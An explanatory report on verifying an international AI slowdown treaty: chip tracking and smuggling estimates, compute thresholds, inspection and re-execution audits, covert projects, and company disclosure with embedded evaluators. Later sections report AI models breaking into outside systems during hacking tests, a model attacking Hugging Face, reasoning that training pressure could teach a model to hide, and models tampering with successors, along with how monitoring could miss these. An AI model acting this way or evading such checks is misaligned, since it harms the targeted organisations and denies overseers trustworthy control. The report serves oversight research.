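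The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports a bill on chip security, says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and requires only a software update. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Shanghai. It would not always show whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia, and it could not distinguish a declared data center from a secret one nearby. A disconnected chip would not reply. An owner who copied the secret key could move the chip and leave an ordinary computer at the approved address to reply in its place.

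American investigators already use a simpler method: they have hidden trackers in the packaging of some server shipments, Fortune (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Some of the trackers are as large as a smartphone. The trackers can show where a box went, but not where the chips are once somebody unpacks them.

China has objected to the idea of chips that report their location. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Days later, an American official confirmed that the US was exploring better location tracking for chips (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). Nvidia opposes backdoors and kill switches in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check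 is neither, because owners would know about it and it could not stop the chip. China might accept that distinction in a treaty that applied the same check to American chips, but it has little reason to welcome a check designed to enforce export controls against it.

### How many chips have been smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

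Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that investigators and reporters had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, which would put the total at 1.2 million. But many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, so it lowered the estimate to about 530,000. It then estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results support each other, although some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of reports.

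Earlier estimates were lower but within the same broad range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst built on that work and put smuggling through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

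The AI Futures Project claims that governments could find 98.5 percent of all AI chips, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice that share. The claim could still be right, because a Chinese government that had signed a treaty could search its own data centers and find chips that Americans had lost track of. But Chinese officials would have to search honestly, and they are also the people who would run a secret project.

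China's own chips are a smaller problem so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Foreign sales records would then still cover most new compute, although some fear that China's own production will soon make a count impossible. That coverage would no longer be assured if Huawei found another source of memory chips.

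### Better algorithms

Counting chips is useful for safety only if doing dangerous things takes large amounts of compute. Belfield gives the main practical argument for counting, which is that regulators can know the amount of compute before training begins. They would prefer to judge a model by its abilities, but often nobody knows those until training is over. Since only a few companies carry out frontier runs, a regulator can use compute to decide which ones to examine without burdening anyone else. Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would greatly weaken the case for his proposals.

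Algorithms have improved steadily. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match the illustrative model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and about 5 × 10²³ after five. A company with 1,000 of the same chips could then train a matching model in two weeks. A registry would probably list a cluster of that size, but there would be far more clusters to watch.

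Frontier developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the newest models remain well above fixed thresholds. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the next model with unfamiliar abilities, but it is unlikely to keep an ability scarce for long once someone has shown how to build it.

China's progress suggests that chips alone do not determine who is ahead. If ability depended only on compute, and developers increased their compute fivefold a year, China's roughly tenfold disadvantage would put it about 17 months behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that it is eight months behind. The comparison is crude because it uses national totals rather than the compute used in individual training runs, but Chinese developers seem to get more from their chips than one would expect from a simple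 count. Copying American methods probably explains part of this.

Critics of Plan A fear a much larger jump. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make rules for giant data centers useless. The commenter wanted to restrict what AI researchers could tell each other and limit advanced work to people with security clearances. One of the plan's authors answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to harsher rules if politicians wanted them.

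Another commenter argued, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on access to large amounts of compute. If he is roughly right, limits on chips would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers could not test their ideas at scale. Otherwise, algorithms could keep improving despite the limits, and a low chip count could give false reassurance. Developers have made most of their recent advances while using more and more compute, which gives his claim some support but also means that nobody has seen how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

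### Compute used outside the main training run

A threshold based on one training run leaves out much of what developers do with their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went into experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models.

Developers also use compute for reinforcement learning after the initial training, and regulators can add this to the total if the law requires it. The calculation is more complicated because generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from it takes six. A company could also split the work into stages and argue that each one was below the threshold.

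Inference creates a different problem, because a model can often solve harder tasks if it generates more reasoning before it answers. Its abilities therefore depend partly on how much compute its users can afford. Compute also limits how many copies can run at once. If the 100,000 illustrative chips ran the finished model as efficiently as they had trained it, they could produce 20 million tokens a second, enough for 200,000 copies each writing 100 tokens a second. Chips are usually less efficient at inference, but even 20,000 copies would be a large workforce.

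This weakens the case for thresholds on training but strengthens the case for counting chips. A thief who stole the model's weights would still need a data center to run thousands of copies. But the unit of counting may have to change. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Memory and the connections between chips matter more for running agents than raw speed. A registry that recorded only operations per second would have missed more than half of the growth in agent capacity.

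Developers can also get around a training threshold by distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's answers and acquires some of its abilities. Training a model with 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters on 10¹² tokens of such answers would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the illustrative run. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. Defenders of compute limits can reply that somebody must first train the large model, and that regulators would notice that run and could then require the model's owner to watch for customers collecting answers in bulk. Such monitoring would not help once the answers had leaked or the large model's weights were public.

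### Training spread over many sites

A developer that could train a frontier model on many small clusters would be much harder to find. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the largest successful distributed run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and that even it used specialized AI chips. Chips in different buildings exchange data slowly, so they spend more time waiting for it. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world.

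The need for power may also lead the largest companies to divide training runs among several sites, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests. It projects that the leading machine in 2030 would need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Dividing the runs would hardly help the companies hide them, since each site would still be enormous. So far the companies have kept building bigger sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

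How much scattered training matters depends on the treaty. If frontier scale means 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run at 0.1 percent of that scale uses 5 × 10²³. A run of that size would not threaten Plan A, which is concerned with projects that could catch up with the leaders. But it is half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training and 50 times the level at which they would require approval. Supporters of a halt would therefore have to police small clusters from the beginning, while supporters of a slowdown could concentrate on large data centers for some years.

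### Surveillance and open-weight models

When the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics called its chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that the rules resemble the way the United States controls medicines such as Xanax. Factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies must prove they are secure, and a database records each sale. Patients and doctors find these controls annoying, but they have not produced a police state, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. AI chips should be easier to control because fewer and larger companies make them.

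Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year. He also roughly estimates that they would move the chip industry from the 40th percentile of American industries to the 75th in how heavily the government regulates it. A chip expert he consulted expected a bigger jump, from the 20th to the 95th.

Alexander also argues that existing checks are stricter than people realize. In January 2026, the Trump administration began to allow case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. This could permit exports of as many as a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Alexander says the rules require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. Hardly anyone called this dystopian.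 But those conditions apply to sales to a rival country, while a registry would apply to American companies buying chips for use at home, where people may reasonably expect more freedom.

The comparison with Xanax works well for a registry, which would hold information about companies and their equipment, but less well for the rest of Plan A. The plan would eventually let China shut down American chips, whereas no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy. Someone could accept the registry but reject the power to shut down chips, and many objections to Plan A's "surveillance" are really objections to that kind of control.

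The rules might eventually cover ordinary computers too. Alexander says that if production of phones and laptops were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to tax them or make manufacturers redesign their chips so that they could not train AI. At current growth rates, this would not happen until the mid-2030s. His estimate assumes that the plan also keeps algorithms from improving too fast. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, the share of the world's devices needed to match today's frontier AI would drop from 5–10 percent to less than half a percent in three years. That would still be tens of millions of devices, too many to gather in secret, but the safety margin would shrink much sooner than it would from rising production alone.

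Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would search people's computers for old ones. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom but doubts it would be a large one, because today's leading open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may stop giving them away if the cost reaches $10 billion. He also expects governments to restrict open models anyway once they can help with serious hacking, since their makers cannot add safeguards after release.

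The AI Futures Project hopes the plan's duty to publish research methods will make up for the loss. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader, so no single government could control everyone's access to AI. Alexander is less confident, because a government might adopt the ban but drop the duty to publish, or order foreign companies to block its citizens. Published methods would also do little for a university laboratory or small business that can afford to run an open model but not to train one.

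Counting chips does not require any of this. A government could keep a complete registry and leave open-weight models alone, and the registry would not show who had downloaded them. The connection is political, because chip rules cannot make weights private again once they are public, and as algorithms improve, people will be able to run more capable models on hardware too small to register. Officials who want to control dangerous abilities will then have to choose between restricting publication and monitoring smaller computers. The second is much closer to what the critics fear.

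## Can rivals check each other without trust?

A chip registry lists the chips each government declares. A rival would also want to know whether the list is complete and whether the chips on it do only what the agreement allows. These questions need different tools, because monitoring equipment in a declared data center reveals nothing about chips elsewhere, and even a complete list does not show whether a chip is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

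In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, some built into chips, some in separate devices and some carried out by people, so that a cheater who got past one would still face the others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

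Some treaty terms would be harder to verify than others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what governments could verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is and how much of it goes to training. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Naci Cankaya argues that such totals are too coarse because they would not reveal whether a company was running a model that had failed its safety tests, or using an approved model for a banned purpose. He wants a record detailed enough to identify every pass of data through a model.

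| Method | What it can detect | What the rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites and purchases | Whatever its spies can find | In use, with large errors |
| Inspectors | Extra or missing chips, unapproved projects | Potentially most trade secrets | Available once trained |
| Network monitoring | Unexplained data going in or out | Fingerprints of the data | Prototypes |
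| Re-running samples | Work that does not match its description | Code and user data, unless the room is sealed | Prototypes |
| Yes-or-no audit | Samples that break the rules | A verdict on each sample | Design stage |
| Features built into chips | Location, and perhaps use | Location, and perhaps a way to stop the chip | Location checks soon, the rest in years |
| Inference-only retrofit | Training at a declared site, which it also hinders | Little, unless it includes re-running | Simple parts within a year |

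### Looking for undeclared chips

Inspectors can check a building against the registry, but they first need to know which buildings to visit. Sales records and whistleblowers provide some leads, and intelligence agencies look for the buildings those sources miss.

Intelligence agencies have typically misjudged a rival's hidden tanks, warheads and similar equipment by about 15 percent, according to the post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A 15 percent error in the central figure would be 420,000 H100-equivalents. Chips should be easier to count than missiles, according to the post, but the United States probably still could not tell whether China had diverted 5 percent of its compute, or 140,000 H100-equivalents.

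A government can gather intelligence on a rival without anyone's permission. But the intelligence is harder to use in a dispute, because a government that accuses its rival may have to choose between showing its evidence and protecting its source.

### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors could enforce a slowdown without any new technology. They would work beside the staff of AI companies and data centers, question them, examine the hardware, and use AI agents to help search company records. The essay compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

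The comparison is convincing for a frontier training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks and needs many people to manage. It is weaker for smaller violations. The inspectors' AI helpers would also need checking if the company under inspection supplied them.

The larger problem is that inspectors could see sensitive information. An American regulator might reasonably have this much access to an American company, but a Chinese inspector with the same access could learn how to build the company's best models. Plan A's rule on publishing research would reduce that concern, but an inspector free to search a company's records might still find its model weights and customers' conversations.

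### Recording the work and re-running a sample

Cankaya's design is meant to replace most of this access with a narrow automatic check. It is built for the worst case, in which the data center's owner is working with its government to cheat and the rival is trying to steal the owner's secrets.

1. Network taps copy all the data that enters or leaves the servers. A glass splitter divides the light in the fiber-optic cable, so the rival's electronics never touch the owner's.
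2. A simple device built by the rival turns each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data says. Only the hashes leave the building, after the owner has confirmed that they contain nothing else.
3. The owner stores the full records on site.
4. The rival picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the stored data, the code and the model weights behind them.
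5. Computers in a sealed room at the data center run the work again and compare the result with the original hash. They also check that the agreement allows that kind of work. Only a verdict leaves the room.

The owner cannot tidy up the records afterward, because the rival already holds the hashes and chooses the sample later.

The design does not require both countries to trust the same chip. There is no accepted way to prove that a processor has no hidden functions, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's proposal. Each country would therefore use computers it had made itself, and the two would compare answers. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), from Oxford, addresses how a cluster's operator could prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work, which is the recording stage of the same problem.

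Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *p* of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the traffic is illicit, the chance that 300 random checks all come back clean is about 5 percent. After 300 clean checks, the rival can therefore be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the traffic is illicit, whatever the size of the data center. Ten thousand clean checks lower that limit to 0.03 percent.

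This also helps deter cheating. If the rival checks only one computation in a thousand, a cheater who runs 3,000 forbidden ones has about a 5 percent chance of escaping every check. Cankaya points out that a government that wants to stay in the treaty has to avoid detection every time it cheats.

These calculations assume that honest work always passes, which is not yet true. AI chips do not always produce the same output twice, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that current prototypes tolerate a mismatch of about 1 percent. If one honest output in a hundred failed, 10,000 checks would produce around 100 failures, and the limit of 0.03 percent would no longer apply. Making the computations repeat exactly would help more than adding checks. One percent of the compute in China is about 28,000 H100-equivalents, and one percent of the American total is about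 140,000.

Mismatches are also a diplomatic problem. Cankaya notes that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cheaters have little to fear if governments excuse every failure as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as cheating. He cites the mistaken American belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous signs. He wants both governments to test the system for typical errors first, and to agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that would end in a finding of error or malice. Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes and would need one for failed checks.

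The yes-or-no verdict protects large secrets well. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take more than 70 million years to leak at 300 one-bit verdicts a day. But a useful trade secret might fit in a few sentences, so the owner would repeat each check on its own computer and inspect every message before it left the building.

The method works better for inference than for training. A chatbot's answer depends on one model and one prompt, so a small computer room can reproduce it. Checking one stage of an ordinary training run could require the whole data center to repeat the work done since the last saved copy of the model. A treaty that allowed some training would therefore need a different audit from one that allowed only inference.

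### Features built into chips

Manufacturers could instead build the checks into the chips. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes two ideas from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that go further than reporting a chip's location. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only with a valid license. A "fixed set" would restrict a chip's network connections so that nobody could combine it with others in a large cluster. More advanced versions might detect and block forbidden work.

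These features would move with the chip, so they could restrain even a chip that its owner had never declared. Most other methods work only at sites the inspectors know about. But chips already in use lack the features, and designing and producing new chips takes years.

Rivals would also have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya would treat any chip from the other side as suspect even after an inspection, and China has objected to the idea of trackable Nvidia chips. Licensing would reveal little about an owner's work, but whoever issued the licenses could refuse to renew them. That power would suit Plan A's kill switch but makes licensing a poor choice for a modest first agreement.

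### Limiting a data center to inference

The inference-only retrofit would restrict the traffic between chips, which training needs to update a model's weights. An update to 10¹² parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte. The cables between racks of AI servers carry about 400 gigabytes a second, so the update takes 2.5 seconds. At 100 megabytes a second, about the speed of a fast internet connection, it would take nearly three hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take almost four months. Yet *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates, from the amount of text Google processes, that a rack with the power of about 100 H100s needs only about 20 kilobytes a second to serve customers. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave room for text but not for services such as video generation.

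The post's author judges that governments could securely remove the fast cables and install the speed limits with a year's notice. Neither step would reveal anything about a company's models. But developers can compress the updates or send them less often, and reinforcement learning needs much less of this traffic in the first place. The author concludes that the simple limits might hardly slow training, and that governments would need at least one of three stronger measures:

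- a check that the declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the site's computation or memory
- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes and reloading only approved models
- re-running outputs accurately enough that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could be something else

No prototype met any of these standards when the post was written. The author later added that the first and third were probably workable and that some prototypes would probably appear within months. Erasing memory looks hardest. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo, proving that a rack's memory was empty took about a day.

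Even the stronger measures might work only for a while, because researchers could invent training methods that get around them. The author guesses this would take at least a year, by which time governments might have better security features in the chips themselves. That guess assumes that people are doing the inventing. If an intelligence explosion had already begun, AIs might get around the limits much faster.

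### Cost and time

According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects the first verification equipment to cost single-digit billions of dollars and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. For a frontier site costing $44 billion per gigawatt, that would be $44 million to $440 million per gigawatt. Cankaya's design goal is a retrofit that costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, which he thinks companies and politicians will accept.

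The price of the equipment leaves out several costs. Governments would have to pay inspectors and guards, some chips would be used to re-run old work, and a company might have to rewrite its software to work with slower connections. These costs would probably still be small compared with the cost of shutting down the data centers.

The time estimates differ more. Kokotajlo expects a crash program to take 6 to 18 months, and Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years. Cankaya wants a system that crews could install in weeks or months, using parts that factories already make, but his design is a draft, and he asks experts to find its mistakes. The AI Futures Project lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track. The short estimates therefore describe what a well-funded emergency effort might achieve, and nobody has begun one.

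Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two verification projects already under way. Amodo is assembling a pilot system that uses network taps and re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. The paper is the builders' own account and gives no results yet. Amodo also says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims they most want to verify, because some of the equipment works for only one kind of rule.

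A treaty would require far more than a test on one or two racks. The system would have to run in hundreds of buildings whose owners might be trying to defeat it, and both governments would have to believe its results. The Institute for Progress wants American officials and companies to set up shared hardware for such tests, and the government's research agencies to fund the science behind them.

Tests in one country would not be enough to establish trust. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to carry out research that both countries could trust. They conclude that checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure vary in maturity and need more testing. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept equipment that only Americans had designed and tried to break, so joint tests could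 save time even before anyone negotiated a treaty.

### What a covert project could do

Perfect monitoring of declared data centers would still leave the hidden chips. If 1.5 percent of 20 million chips were undeclared, a covert project could have 300,000. At the same useful speed as in the earlier training example, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they could finish a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days:

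300,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.2 × 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

Hidden chips on this scale could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in about 48 days, producing a model close to today's frontier. Any defense of a treaty therefore has to argue that a covert project would advance more slowly than the declared ones.

It would be a large undertaking. The chips alone would draw about 210 megawatts if they were H100s, which use roughly 700 watts each. If China held them all, they would make up more than a tenth of the compute ChinaTalk estimates the country has. But that amount is plausible, since Epoch AI found evidence that nearly as much compute had been diverted or was missing by the end of 2025.

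Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, quote the project's written estimate as 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, that both governments are competent, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of cheating. Alexander's figure of 1.5 percent is just above that range, so it is close to a bad case. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

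Far more than 300,000 chips could be hidden by the time a deal begins. According to the same discussion, the team's median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. That many could complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over two days.

A hidden project could finish one training run quickly and still fall behind, because developers also need compute for experiments. Total compute is therefore a better guide to the pace of progress. At the end of 2025, 300,000 chips would have been about a sixth of what OpenAI used, or a twentieth of what the five leading developers used together. In a reply that Mowshowitz collected, one of the plan's authors says the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. That is a bigger gap than today's figures give for a project with 1.5 percent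 of the world's chips, but it is plausible if the hidden share is nearer the middle of the team's range.

The gap between the declared projects and a covert one should grow while the agreement lasts. If declared compute doubled every year and the covert project got no more chips, its size relative to declared compute would fall by seven-eighths in three years. If monitoring stopped it from secretly using the expert-level AIs in declared data centers, it would also lack the best AI researchers. But it could copy the declared projects' published methods without repeating their failed experiments.

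The argument weakens when the declared projects stop, because a slower project could catch up with them or pass them during Plan A's pause at expert level. The plan's estimate that this would take more than a decade depends on a forecast of how quickly a small group could improve its algorithms. If hidden researchers found one large improvement and kept it secret, counting chips would underestimate how fast they could progress.

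Starting a deal early would also make cheating less dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion. A cheater would then start with AIs that could already do much of the research.

Under a halt, no declared project would be moving ahead of the covert one. The covert project's 300,000 chips could reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half hours.

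## Does disclosure show outsiders what they need to know?

Outsiders depend mostly on what a company discloses to learn whether its model deceives people, whether the company's safeguards would stop it, and how much work the company is doing on the model's successor. Inspectors and monitoring equipment can show that the company trained a large model, but they cannot show these things.

| Disclosure | What a regulator could infer | What a rival could infer |
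|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Which dangers the company promises to test for, and what it says it will do about them | Little |
| Model report | How a model did on the company's tests | Which abilities are within reach |
| Incident report | Which safeguards failed, and whether other companies have the same fault | Weak points in the company's defenses |
| Models used only inside the company | How far its best AI is ahead of what the public can use | The size of its lead |
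| Share of research done by AI | Whether an intelligence explosion may be starting | How fast the lead could grow |
| Values a model is trained toward | What behavior to test for | Little, unless the training methods come with them |

Safety frameworks are common but reveal little about what a company actually does. By February 2025, at least eight companies had published one, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the *Updates* page of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A published statement of values has a similar weakness, because a company could train a hidden loyalty into a model and leave it out of the statement.

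Model reports have usually covered a finished model shortly before its release. The AI safety organization Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the model that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also warns that a model working inside a company could tamper with its successor long before the public heard of either.

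### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on whether they disclose each of 100 pieces of information about their models and practices. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their training compute and the effects of their models after release.

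The researchers changed some indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the fall does not mean that the same companies disclosed 18 points less. Companies also earn points for disclosing a fact whether or not it is reassuring. IBM's high score shows that a large company can be open, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose from openness. For a treaty, the lack of disclosure about training compute matters most, because nearly every proposed limit depends on knowing how much compute was used.

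Even a company that wants to disclose its failures may not find them all. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

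The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside review had exposed a gap in the company's own search, but the wider search relied on Claude to judge the behavior of Claude models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more detailed than an ordinary safety framework. One long section makes eight claims to support the conclusion that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers a model that Anthropic had not released and describes how the company monitors its own use of AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several of the report's embarrassing admissions, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also let grading during training affect the models'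 written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the risk will be low for the next, more capable model.

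The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

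METR had much more access for two papers in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

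Anthropic redacted nothing from a review about misaligned models but redacted most of the key evidence about the pace of its research. Officials would need evidence about pace to tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun, but it is harder to publish safely because details of how AI speeds up research can show competitors how to do the same. Publishing everything might not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

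Outside reviews can still improve what the public sees. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI later made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes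 that the company can require the team to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR will look for dangerous behavior in OpenAI's models, Transluce will examine the company's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. The terms below come from the companies' and evaluators' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

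| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with some unreleased models | The same, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
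| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyze models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some |

Transluce said its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can study a model that the public cannot use, but the results will go only to OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Yet Apollo argued for putting evaluators inside companies because internal models may pose some of the most serious risks. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, so a regulator with legal powers would at least know what to ask for.

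The rules on talking to employees drew the most criticism. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

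Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

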